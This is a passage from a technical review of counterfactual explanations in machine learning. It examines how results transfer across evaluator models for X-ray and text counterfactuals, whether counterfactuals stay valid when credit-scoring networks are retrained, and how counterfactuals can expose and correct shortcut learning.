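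The choice of oracle also affects whether AlexNet or ConvNeXt appears to have the more transferable counterfactuals. With UNet as the oracle, AlexNet leads by 43% to 40%, but with Swin, ConvNeXt leads by 54% to 39%. ConvNeXt and Swin are the two large, accurate networks in the set, and each assigned the target class to the other's counterfactual images more often than AlexNet or UNet did. They may share sensitivities that weaker networks lack. The results also vary between classes, with standard deviations of up to 23 points, so a three-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

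The choice of target matters about as much. When Väth and colleagues used less similar targets, such as guacamole for a cheetah, the oracle scores for the robust network fell by 21–24 points. Averaging over all 11 targets would therefore have made the same method look much worse.

### Six evaluators for the same X-rays

Using an oracle to rank methods is less demanding than using it to measure a rate. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues tested whether a ranking stays the same when the oracle changes. They compared generators that add or remove pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Each generator encodes an X-ray together with the patient's real attributes (view position, sex, age and effusion status), switches the effusion status, and decodes the result. The counterfactuals don't explain a particular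 model, so the oracles check whether the requested change appears, not whether a flip carries over from one classifier to another.

Xing and colleagues scored every counterfactual with six independently trained public classifiers. Four come from TorchXRayVision (TXV), a library of X-ray models. The fifth, CheXzero, learned from X-rays without hand-made labels. The sixth is a linear classifier that uses features from RAD-DINO, a larger image network.

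The evaluators differ in quality, which is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random X-ray with effusion a higher score than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Their scores are also not directly comparable, since one evaluator separates the classes best at a threshold of 0.10 and another at 0.76. With a shared threshold of 0.5, some of them would have classified almost every X-ray as healthy. Xing and colleagues therefore gave each evaluator the threshold that maximised the sum of its sensitivity (the share of X-rays with effusion that it detects) and its specificity (the share of X-rays without effusion that it correctly classifies as negative).

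These are the shares of counterfactuals on which each evaluator registered the change:

| | CheXzero | RAD-DINO | TXV, all data | TXV, CheXpert | TXV, NIH | TXV, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.864 |
| Threshold | 0.496 | 0.101 | 0.317 | 0.757 | 0.507 | 0.103 |
| HVAE, 40 steps | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Diffusion | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
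| S-SPEC | 19.8% | 17.8% | 25.5% | 22.7% | 24.1% | 25.3% |
| Image-space flow | 26.6% | 22.8% | 27.3% | 22.6% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| HVAE, 20 steps | 43.8% | 26.1% | 34.2% | 28.4% | 28.8% | 30.3% |
| RadCF | 45.4% | 47.2% | 45.0% | 32.0% | 41.6% | 47.2% |
| HVAE, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 76.6% |

HVAE is a hierarchical variational auto-encoder, which generates an image from several layers of codes. RadCF, the new method, is a flow that works on compressed images. S-SPEC adapts a pretrained version of RadCF by adding a small number of weights.

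The ranking is the same in every column, except that S-SPEC and the image-space flow, which are nearly tied, swap places for two of the TXV evaluators. Xing and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of methods that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so one swap gives $\tau=(20-1)/21\approx0.90$. The average $\tau$ over all pairs of evaluators is 0.949.

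The rates themselves vary much more. On the same images, RadCF changed the effusion finding in 32% of cases according to one evaluator and 47% according to two others. The 32% figure comes from the evaluator with the lowest AUC.

A rough calculation suggests that much of this spread comes from the evaluators' errors. The rates must count changes in an evaluator's answer, not just its final answer, because CheXzero wrongly finds effusion in about 30% of X-rays without it, and a method that changed nothing would otherwise score far more than HVAE's 0.9%. An evaluator therefore registers a perfect change only if it is right about both the original and the counterfactual. If its errors on the two are unrelated, the probability of this is sensitivity times specificity, whether the change adds effusion or removes it. That is $0.682\times0.697\approx0.48$ for the weakest evaluator and $0.803\times0.776\approx0.62$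 for the TXV ResNet-50. Dividing RadCF's rates by these probabilities raises them from 32% to 67% for the weakest evaluator and from 47% to 76% for the ResNet-50, and the results for all six evaluators fall between 67% and 77%. The errors on two versions of one patient's X-ray are probably related, so these figures aren't reliable estimates of RadCF's true success rate, but they vary much less between evaluators than the original rates do.

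### Training a generator on classifiers' answers

The fine-tuned HVAE scored higher than RadCF with all six evaluators. Fine-tuning used the outputs of five frozen ResNet-50 classifiers as a training signal, along with terms that keep the image close to the original and plausible under the generator. Without fine-tuning, HVAE scored 1–2% in one setting and 26–44% in the other.

Several new evaluators, with very different designs and training from the generator's five judges, also registered its changes. The fine-tuning must therefore have taught it something more general about how classifiers detect effusion than the quirks of those judges. Its highest score, 76.6%, came from the ResNet-50 evaluator, which shares the judges' architecture, while CheXzero, with the same AUC, gave it 62.7%. This could be a sign of some overfitting to the architecture, although the ResNet-50 evaluator also gave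 most of the other methods high scores.

By the rough calculation above, the fine-tuned generator exceeds the ceiling for all six evaluators. Its images probably show effusion more plainly than typical real cases do.

It also changed much more than the effusion. When it switched the effusion status, a separate classifier still recognised the patient's sex in only 77% of cases, compared with 97% for RadCF. An age estimator's error was 14.7 years, compared with 5.8, and the realism measure, on which lower is better, was 12.8, compared with 0.8. Checks on the other attributes exposed these changes. Adding more evaluators like the six used would not have done so, because they all test only for effusion.

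Xing and colleagues point out that they had six evaluators only for effusion. For view, sex and age, they repeated the scoring with the RAD-DINO classifier alone, so it is unknown whether those rankings are as stable.

### When a language model writes the change

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, a method that uses a language model to write text counterfactuals. The language model receives a text, its current label and a target label, and edits the text. The explained model, a BERT classifier, then labels the result. If BERT gives the target label, the process stops. Otherwise the language model gets feedback, such as BERT's confidence or the words that most influenced its prediction, and tries again up to five times.

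Wang, Wang and Feldhus used film reviews from IMDb (positive or negative), articles from AG News (four topics) and sentence pairs from SNLI. For each SNLI pair, the classifier decides whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They edited the premise in one test and the hypothesis in another.

To test transfer, they gave the edits made for BERT to a RoBERTa classifier. They also ran two variants that used RoBERTa in making the edits. The figures below are for LLaMA 3.3, the largest of their three language models, with BERT's or RoBERTa's confidence as the feedback. The last two rows are for FIZLE, an earlier method that prompts the language model once and uses no classifier.

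| Edits and test | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and stopping from BERT, tested on BERT | 99.6% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| The same edits, tested on RoBERTa | 94.4% | 80.4% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Feedback from BERT, stopping from RoBERTa, tested on RoBERTa | 99.5% | 89.6% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| Feedback and stopping from RoBERTa, tested on RoBERTa | 100% | 88.0% | 66.5% | 83.0% |
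| FIZLE, tested on BERT | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| FIZLE, tested on RoBERTa | 95.6% | 34.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

Each rate is the share of all attempts in which a classifier's answer changes. The rates don't show how many of BERT's flips RoBERTa reproduced, and on SNLI RoBERTa changed its answer more often than BERT did. They do give a lower bound, because if BERT flips on a share $p$ of the edits and RoBERTa on a share $q$, then RoBERTa must also flip on at least $(p+q-1)/p$ of the edits that flip BERT. This bound is 94% for IMDb and 78% for AG News, but only 40% for SNLI premises and 50% for SNLI hypotheses, so real transfer on SNLI could be anywhere from those levels to 100%.

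The language model also affects the results. With OLMo 2, the smallest of the three, the SNLI rates fell from 66% with BERT to 44% with RoBERTa for premises, and from 83% to 62% for hypotheses.

### Does early stopping explain the transfer?

Wang, Wang and Feldhus conclude that edits transfer mainly because early stopping keeps the language model from overfitting to the boundary of the explained model. They also find that the source of the feedback matters little. The table supports the second finding, since replacing BERT's feedback with RoBERTa's changed the results by less than two percentage points.

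The evidence for early stopping is weaker. The variant that stops when RoBERTa's prediction flips scores up to 14 points higher on RoBERTa, but the edits are then selected partly using the model they are tested on, so this isn't transfer to an independent oracle. When Wang, Wang and Feldhus removed early stopping, the flip rate on AG News with OLMo and confidence feedback fell from 78% to 51%, because later revisions undid edits that had already worked. They measured this only on BERT. Testing the conclusion would require running the same edits, with and without early stopping, on RoBERTa.

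For images, stopping the edit as soon as the classifier's prediction flips tends to reduce transfer. Text may behave differently because its smallest change is a whole word. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" changes a review's sentiment sharply in one step, and there may be no intermediate version that would flip only one classifier.

### A writer who already knows the labels

Language models can write a negative review or a business article without learning anything from BERT. On IMDb, this explains nearly all the transfer. LLaMA averaged 0.01 revisions per review, so almost every first draft flipped BERT's prediction without feedback. FIZLE's edits, which involve no classifier, flipped RoBERTa's predictions slightly more often than iFlip's did. The high transfer rate is good evidence that the edits changed the sentiment, but it reveals almost nothing about BERT.

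On SNLI, FIZLE also did better on RoBERTa than iFlip with BERT's confidence, whichever of the three language models wrote the edits. This may be because iFlip revises a draft that flips RoBERTa but not BERT, and the revision may lose the change that flipped RoBERTa.

AG News is the exception, with iFlip's edits flipping RoBERTa in 80% of cases and FIZLE's in 35%. BERT evidently helped, but perhaps only by determining when iFlip stopped. In tests with OLMo on BERT, retrying without feedback reached 74%, compared with 79% for feedback about randomly chosen words and 78% for feedback about BERT's confidence. iFlip's edits also resembled the original article less, with a semantic similarity of 0.47 compared with 0.71 for FIZLE's, so some of the gain may come from rewriting more of the text.

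A language model that rewrites text towards a label therefore has much the same role as the helper in cone projection, and FIZLE is the closest equivalent here to the untrained network. An edit's transfer can count as evidence about the explained model only if the edit transfers better than those the language model makes alone.

RoBERTa's prediction can also flip when the true label has not changed. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports that edits designed to fool a classifier while preserving the meaning transferred between models to a moderate degree. Edits made against BERT, the most accurate of the three models tested, transferred best. Transfer was also greater for sentence pairs like those in SNLI than for single texts, so a flip on SNLI is weaker evidence of a real change in meaning than a flip on film reviews.

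### Asking readers instead

In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), Wang, Nguyen and colleagues compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Five language models edited texts from AG News, SNLI and SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The edits were meant to change each text's true label, so no model was being explained. Participants chose the best label for 45 edited texts from each combination of language model and dataset.

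The classifiers that were most accurate on ordinary texts often agreed least with people about edited ones. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on AG News, are about 95% accurate on its ordinary articles, compared with 80% for the general language model Phi-4. But in one set of edited articles, people judged that the topic had changed in 80% of cases, compared with 61% for Phi-4, 37% for RoBERTa and 35% for BERT. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that independent models not fine-tuned on the dataset were closest to the participants about twice as often as they were furthest away. The ratio was roughly reversed for independent fine-tuned models.

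This matters for iFlip, whose explained model and oracle are both fine-tuned classifiers. The 35% for FIZLE on AG News may understate how many articles a reader would say had changed topic, and some of iFlip's advantage may come from rewriting articles until they suit that kind of classifier.

People aren't a perfect standard either. They judged that all the SNLI edits had changed the label, whichever language model wrote them, while BERT found a change in 66–70%. The participants agreed with one another only moderately, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. In one example, a language model tried to turn a baseball report into business news by having the pitcher Randy Johnson strike out "deals" over several "quarters" and end a losing streak in the stock market. Readers might call this business or sport depending on whether they know who Johnson is. The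 text has no clear true label, so if two oracles disagreed about it, we would learn little about either of them.

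## Retrained copies of the same network on loan and credit data

Someone who follows a counterfactual explanation may spend months paying off debt or building up savings. The lender may retrain its model in the meantime, and the advice then has to work on the new network. Several research groups have simulated this situation with tables of personal data. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether a flip in the prediction depends on one training run, because the oracle can share the explained model's design and nearly all of its data.

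### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that many models fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for some individuals. Two models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs £5,000 more income under one model and £15,000 more under another that is just as accurate. If the lender switches from the first model to the second, an applicant who raises their income by £5,000 as advised could still be refused.

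Retrained networks can agree with the original on most ordinary cases but still disagree on many counterfactuals. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained small networks on four tabular datasets and retrained each one 25 times from new random starts. On average, a retrained network disagreed with the original on 4.57% of test cases. On the breast cancer dataset, only 50% of the counterfactuals made with the method of Wachter and colleagues kept their target class after retraining.

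The two figures are compatible because a search that penalises distance stops just past the boundary, where retrained networks disagree most. If the boundary shifts at random from run to run, about half of the retrained networks will put it farther from the applicant and reject the counterfactual. The search can raise that share by moving in a direction where its own network's boundary is unusually close.

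### Two hundred retrained networks per dataset

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens on six datasets. Three concern credit: German Credit (1,000 people), Taiwanese Credit (30,000 people) and HELOC (10,459 US applications for credit secured on a home). The other three are medical, covering epileptic seizures, fetal heart monitoring and doses of the drug warfarin. The networks had one to three hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 16 units for German Credit and 100 and 32 for HELOC.

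For each dataset, Black and colleagues made counterfactuals for one network and then trained 200 more networks with the same settings. A hundred of these started from the original random weights but lacked one training example, a different one each time. The other hundred used all the training data but started from new random weights. The invalidation rate of a counterfactual $x'$ is the share of retrained networks $f_i$ that disagree with the explained network $f$ about it:

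$$\text{IV}(x')=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_i(x')\neq f(x')\bigr]$$

Averaged over all counterfactuals, this is one minus the original oracle score, with 100 oracles instead of one. The table gives the rates for the credit data, first with one example removed and then with a new random start.

| Search method | German Credit | HELOC | Taiwanese Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of changes | 41 / 56% | 30 / 43% | 30 / 78% |
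| Smallest straight-line distance | 36 / 56% | 55 / 61% | 27 / 72% |
| Gradient attack with a growing size limit | 28 / 61% | 4 / 11% | 4 / 24% |
| Prototype-guided search | 25 / 40% | 25 / 34% | 29 / 53% |
| Auto-encoder search | 20 / 35% | 5 / 15% | 2 / 20% |
| Stable Neighbor Search, from smallest distance | 0 / 6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 4% |

The Taiwanese Credit training set has 22,500 examples, yet leaving out a single one invalidated more than a quarter of the counterfactuals from the two smallest-change searches. The highest invalidation rate in the experiment was 94%, for the gradient attack on the seizure data.

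On Taiwanese Credit, 72–78% of networks retrained from a new random start rejected the smallest-change counterfactuals. Random shifts of the boundary alone would not produce rates so far above 50%. The searches found many changes that exploit one network's quirks, although Freiesleben expected such changes to be less of a problem for tabular data than for images.

The auto-encoder search's invalidation rates make it look better than it is because they cover only the cases where it found a counterfactual, which were 38% of cases on German Credit and 14% on Taiwanese Credit.

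### Why a larger change is not a reliable cure

If a counterfactual fails because it is too close to the decision boundary, moving it farther past the boundary works for a linear model but may not for a network with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs). A linear model has one flat boundary, so moving farther past it always increases the distance from it. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces, and a step away from one piece can lead towards another.

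In a made-up example of the problem, a network with a single input approves applicants whose input is between 0 and 2 and refuses everyone else. The applicant starts at −1.

| Counterfactual | Distance from applicant | Distance from nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The third counterfactual requires the largest change from the applicant and is no safer than the first. Black and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two pieces of the boundary are at right angles, a point that has moved away from the first piece can then move onto the second without getting any closer to the first.

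In experiments by Black and colleagues, a straight-line fit on distance explained only 1–17% of the variation in invalidation rates. On Taiwanese Credit, the smallest-distance search moved people an average of 2.65 units and had a 72% invalidation rate when networks were retrained from new random starts. The gradient attack moved people an average of 0.75 units and had a 24% rate. The smallest-distance search presumably found larger changes because it stopped in poor solutions. A straight-line fit could miss a threshold below which no counterfactual is stable, and Black and colleagues do conclude that a stable counterfactual usually needs more than the minimum change.

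### Stable Neighbor Search

Black and colleagues propose searching for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. They derive this from a bound on how much retraining only the last layer can change the network's average gradient near a point. The bound is smaller where the network is confident and where the earlier layers have a small Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum rate at which their output changes with the input.

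Searching for such places directly would require second derivatives, which are slow to compute. Black and colleagues therefore replace the goal with a simpler one. They follow the straight line from an input of all zeros to the candidate $x'$ and maximise the area under the network's output $\sigma$ along it:

$$\arg\max_{\|x'-x'_0\|\le\delta}\;\int_0^1\sigma(t\,x')\,dt$$

Here $x'_0$ is an ordinary counterfactual and $\delta$ limits how far the search may move from it. If the output for one candidate stays at 0.1 until $t=0.9$ and then jumps to 0.95, the area is about 0.19. If the output for another reaches 0.95 at $t=0.3$ and stays there, the area is about 0.70. Both candidates have the same final confidence, but the first lies just past a steep jump.

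The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a counterfactual with any existing method.
2. Run the network on ten points along the line from zero to the counterfactual, and add up the outputs.
3. Move the counterfactual in the direction that raises this sum fastest.
4. If it is now more than $\delta$ from its starting position, pull it back to that distance. Then repeat from step 2, for 200 steps in total.

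The theory only loosely supports this. The bound does not limit the invalidation rate itself, and it stays above zero even if the last layer doesn't change. The choice of line is also somewhat arbitrary. An input of all zeros represents an average applicant in the German data, where Black and colleagues centred the features, but in HELOC it represents someone with the lowest possible value of every feature.

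The results are nevertheless strong. Starting from the smallest-distance counterfactuals, the method reduced invalidation on HELOC from 55–61% to zero, but it increased the average distance about 15-fold, from 0.11 to 1.71. The extra distance alone can't explain the improvement, because on German Credit a method that moved people less also had a lower invalidation rate with new random starts. The auto-encoder search moved them 7.15 units and had a 35% rate, while Stable Neighbor Search, started from the gradient attack, moved them 3.03 units and had a 12% rate.

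### Do realistic changes survive better?

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, had earlier tested a different remedy, keeping counterfactuals close to real data. They used HELOC and another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, with linear models and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) instead of neural networks. They made counterfactuals for one model and tested them on others whose error rate was within five percentage points of the first model's.

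For almost every model, counterfactuals from an auto-encoder trained on the data transferred more often than those from two methods that search for the smallest change. The main exception was on HELOC, where they did slightly worse when transferred from a random forest to linear models. They also required larger changes, as expected, because a search restricted to realistic inputs has fewer candidates.

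For example, one refused borrower had been 30–59 days late with a payment three times and more than 90 days late four times, but never 60–89 days late. One smallest-change search removed one delay of 30–59 days and added two of 60–89 days. The other set the number of property loans to −0.13. The auto-encoder search set all three late-payment counts to zero and barely changed anything else, which makes the borrower resemble people who repay.

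Even realistic counterfactuals can fail when a network is retrained. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (Hamman, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) tested the most realistic counterfactual possible, the nearest real record that the explained network accepts. On HELOC, only 51% of these records kept their class when the network was retrained from new random starts. The nearest accepted record to a refused applicant will often be a borderline case, and the explained network may have accepted it by mistake. Kostrzewa and Zięba report 83% for a similar method on HELOC, but they used smaller networks and stopped training early. Their figure is also an average over several kinds of model change, some much milder than a new random start.

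### A guarantee and its assumptions

Hamman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a counterfactual would survive retraining. No method can provide one for every possible new model, because someone could always build a model that copies the old one everywhere except at that counterfactual. They therefore define a "naturally-occurring" model change by three assumptions about a new model $M$ and the old model $m$:

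- At any fixed input, the average output of the possible new models equals the old model's output.
- One constant $\gamma$ limits how fast the output of any new model can change with the input.
- The outputs of new models vary little from one to another on the data manifold.

The weights themselves may change completely. To measure a counterfactual's stability, Hamman and colleagues draw $k$ random points $x_i$ around it from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

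$$R(x')=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i)-\gamma\,\|x'-x_i\|\bigr)$$

This is the old model's average output nearby, minus an allowance for how much a new model's output could differ between the neighbours and $x'$ itself. The guarantee, for a counterfactual on the data manifold, is

$$\Pr\bigl(M(x')\ge R(x')-\varepsilon\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(\frac{-k\varepsilon^2}{8(\gamma_m+\gamma)^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

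where $\gamma_m$ is the old model's own limit on its rate of change. If $R(x')-\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, a new model will very probably accept the counterfactual.

The probability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, although sampling more neighbours can't make retraining less random. The theorem limits that randomness separately, by requiring every new model's neighbourhood average to differ from the old model's by less than $\varepsilon/2$. It therefore assumes much of the agreement that an applicant would want it to establish.

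The first assumption is also doubtful for counterfactuals. It may hold for an input chosen in advance, but a counterfactual search selects inputs that get an unusually high output from one network, and other networks will tend to give them a lower one. On HELOC, only 13.5% of the smallest-distance counterfactuals remained valid after retraining from a new random start, which is hard to reconcile with an average output that stays the same.

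The allowance for neighbours is demanding too. With the 40 features of HELOC and the $\sigma$ of 0.1 that Hamman and colleagues chose, a random neighbour is about 0.63 units away. Since $m$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can only reach 0.5 if $\gamma$ is below about 0.8. They point out that $\gamma$ is often unknown, and their experiments use a version with no guarantee, in which the observed difference $|m(x')-m(x_i)|$ replaces $\gamma\|x'-x_i\|$.

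They turn it into two methods. T-Rex:I starts from an ordinary counterfactual and follows the gradient of the stability measure until it passes a threshold. T-Rex:NN picks the nearest real record that passes. Hamman and colleagues tested both on 50 networks retrained from new random starts, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. They also scored realism with an outlier detector that gives 1 to an input that resembles the data and −1 to an outlier. These are the averages for HELOC and for the fetal heart data:

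| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance | HELOC: realism | Fetal heart: survived | Fetal heart: distance | Fetal heart: realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 13.5% | 0.11 | 0.75 | 19.7% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| T-Rex:I | 98.5% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 97.9% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 100% | 1.07 | −1.00 |
| Nearest accepted record | 51.1% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 70.5% | 0.15 | 1.00 |
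| T-Rex:NN | 84.0% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Removing 1% of the training data as well as changing the random start made little further difference.

Hamman and colleagues also compared their measure with simpler ones on German Credit. With a threshold of 0.8 on the network's confidence alone, 61% of counterfactuals survived retraining, compared with 84% when the same threshold applied to the full measure. But the full measure also produced larger changes to the input. When the average distance was 0.76 for both, confidence alone did slightly better, with 71% surviving against 67%. On this dataset at least, much of the benefit may come from requiring larger changes, regardless of which measure is used.

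### Why explanations from CADEX transferred so well

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these failure rates. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019) trained a network on the German loan data and generated counterfactuals for it with a method called CADEX. They then tested these on a random forest trained on the same data. Over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, 86.1% of the counterfactuals also changed the forest's prediction. On German Credit, Black and colleagues found that only 39–65% of ordinary counterfactuals still worked when they retrained the same network from a new random start.

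Moore and colleagues counted only people for whom the network and the forest originally gave the same prediction, but this filter probably doesn't explain the high figure. If the network rejects an applicant whom the forest would accept, the forest will probably accept the counterfactual too. This would count as a success in the invalidation rate even though the forest's prediction never changed, so leaving out such cases should, if anything, lower the figure. The filter does mean that the 86.1% excludes the people whom predictive multiplicity affects most.

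The kind of change each method makes is a more likely explanation. CADEX follows the gradient, but it changes only a few attributes and returns only valid values. For instance, account status has to jump from "overdrawn" to "no checking account", and whole-number attributes have to stay whole. Such jumps often move a counterfactual well past the boundary. The searches that Black and colleagues tested could stop at a fraction of a category, where the training data put no constraint on the network.

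The explained networks also differed in size and training. The network in the CADEX experiment had a single hidden layer of 15 units and, with 61 inputs, would have fewer than 1,000 weights. Moore and colleagues stopped training it when its error on held-out data began to rise. Black and colleagues' network for German Credit had about 17,000 weights and trained for 100 rounds on only 700 people, which leaves far more room for it to learn quirks.

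A random forest isn't necessarily a harder test than a retrained network, even though it is a very different kind of model. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that changing a network's width or depth altered 4.69% of test predictions, almost the same as the 4.57% for a new random start. Testing CADEX counterfactuals on retrained copies of the network they were generated for would show how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the network. Moore and colleagues make a similar suggestion for future work, which is to train several networks and search all of them until an explanation transfers.

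### Counterfactuals built to survive retraining

Recent methods often achieve survival rates close to 100%, although the result can depend heavily on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared eight methods on the same 200 changed versions of each explained network. The changes included new random starts, missing or additional data, mislabelled examples, different architectures and small random shifts of the weights. These are the average survival rates and distances for some of the methods:

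| Method | HELOC: survived | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: survived | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest real record | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

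RobX works much like T-Rex. It checks the explained network's output at random points around a candidate and moves the candidate towards a nearby real record that passes the same check. BetaRCE trains 32 extra networks on resampled data and looks for a counterfactual that they accept. Kostrzewa and Zięba kept these 32 networks out of the evaluation.

APΔS makes many small random changes to the explained network's weights and keeps a counterfactual only if it survives them. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived this kind of change, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. A certificate for small weight changes is therefore weak evidence that a counterfactual will survive retraining. On HELOC, APΔS had a high survival rate and the smallest distances of any method, which is further evidence that distance alone doesn't determine stability. The size of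 the weight changes probably matters, since the method allowed changes about six times as large on HELOC as on the breast cancer data.

When Kostrzewa and Zięba instead set the size from independently initialised networks, it became roughly 80 to 100 times as large on the breast cancer data, and APΔS found no counterfactual in any of their trials. Independently trained networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. *ElliCE* (2026) instead defines the set of possible models as those with nearly equal accuracy, approximates this set with an ellipsoid, and finds counterfactuals that are valid for every model inside the ellipsoid.

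*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* reports that an ordinary search for realistic changes did poorly on HELOC. Its counterfactuals kept their class on 79.5% of neural networks retrained with additional data and on 65.4% of networks trained on different samples. Both figures were about 42% for logistic regression, a simple linear model, so using a simple model doesn't make a counterfactual near the decision boundary robust to retraining. At its strictest setting, the consensus method raised all four figures to nearly 98% or more.

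### Safer to follow or more informative?

A counterfactual that stays valid across hundreds of retrainings is safer for an applicant to follow, if the lender retrains in a similar way. It is weaker evidence about the data, because networks with the same design can also agree on inputs that the data provide no information about.

The fetal heart results of Hamman and colleagues are the clearest example. Every counterfactual from Stable Neighbor Search remained valid across fifty networks trained from different random starts, yet the outlier detector classified every one as unlike the data. Networks often extrapolate in the same direction beyond their training data, so they can give the same prediction for a sufficiently extreme input even if it is unrealistic.

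The consensus method keeps its search near the data, but its strictest setting produced less realistic counterfactuals. For neural networks on HELOC, the average distance to the nearest training examples of the target class rose from 0.44 when the method required an agreement of 0.7 to 0.54 when it required 0.9. For logistic regression, it rose from 0.59 to 0.87.

Stable counterfactuals can also obscure where the decision boundary is. On HELOC, the strict version of RobX produced changes about 40% larger than the balanced version did, although counterfactuals from both stayed valid after essentially every retraining. An applicant can rely on the stricter advice but learns less from it about how much change the lender's model requires. A fragile counterfactual would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know how that model treats borderline cases.

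Even a realistic and stable change may not be a good reason to grant a loan. For every woman their network refused, Moore and colleagues could find a counterfactual that changed her sex to male. If this bias comes from the loan records, retrained networks will learn it too, and the counterfactual will transfer. Pawelczyk and colleagues distinguish the causes of a classifier's behavior from the causes of events in the world. Every model trained on the data may rate a borrower with no late payments on file as safer, but erasing late payments from the file would not make the borrower more likely to repay.

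## An oracle trained on cleaner data, to tell a shortcut from a real feature

Networks retrained on biased loan records will probably share the bias, so checking whether they agree can't reveal it. Comparing them with an oracle trained on cleaner data may reveal it.

### Why separate networks learn the same shortcut

When two features predict the label equally well, different networks can rely on different ones, but in practice they tend to rely on the same one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a set of images of stars and moons in which the object's shape, its position and the number of white pixels each predict the label. People usually go by shape, but a standard network learned to go by position. Testing the network on more images of the same kind can't reveal this, because all three features give the right answers there.

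*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) attributes such preferences to a feature's availability, or how easily a network can extract and use it. Networks sometimes rely on an available feature even when another one predicts the label better. This bias was stronger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth. A new random initialization doesn't change which feature is easier to extract, so a retrained deep network will probably learn the same shortcut.

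A network that relies on a shortcut can score very well on ordinary tests. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The class depends on the brightness of the square, but in 98% of the training images the brightness of the background also matches the class. Their network scored 97.5% on similar images and 51.1% on images in which the background is unrelated to the class. A network that looked only at the background would score 98% and 50%. On microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, where the colour of the stain reveals the hospital, the scores were 99.0% and 55.3%. A second network trained on the same images of squares would very likely confirm a counterfactual that changed only the background.

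### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues encountered this problem in 2023 in a toxicology test that requires counting follicles in rats' ovaries. Growing follicles have more layers of granulosa cells than primordial ones, and a network trained to tell them apart was highly accurate. Heatmaps of the pixels that supported its predictions didn't reveal how it distinguished them. Counterfactuals changed the follicles' size but not their cell layers, which revealed that the network had learned size as a shortcut, since growing follicles are usually larger.

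Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses such counterfactuals to correct the network. It needs a teacher, which can be a person or an oracle trained on more representative data:

1. For each training image in a sample, search for a counterfactual of the other class. Bender and colleagues used the flow-based search of Dombrowski and colleagues and stopped at 80% confidence. They deliberately went past the boundary, because new training examples right on the boundary would hardly move it.
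2. Ask the teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has, the image is a "true counterfactual" and gets the target label. If not, it is a "false counterfactual" and keeps its original label.
3. Add the image and its label to the training data, and retrain the network.
4. Make counterfactuals for the validation images and record the feedback accuracy, which is the share that the teacher accepts as true. Repeat from step 1, and keep the version of the network with the highest feedback accuracy.

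Suppose every blond person in the training photographs has a copyright tag in the corner, and nobody else does. The search fades the tag in a blond woman's photograph until the network predicts "not blond". The teacher still labels the image "blond", so the training data gains a blond person without a tag, a combination it lacked before. After enough such examples, the tag no longer predicts the label. The teacher only has to label the hair color and doesn't have to identify the tag as the problem.

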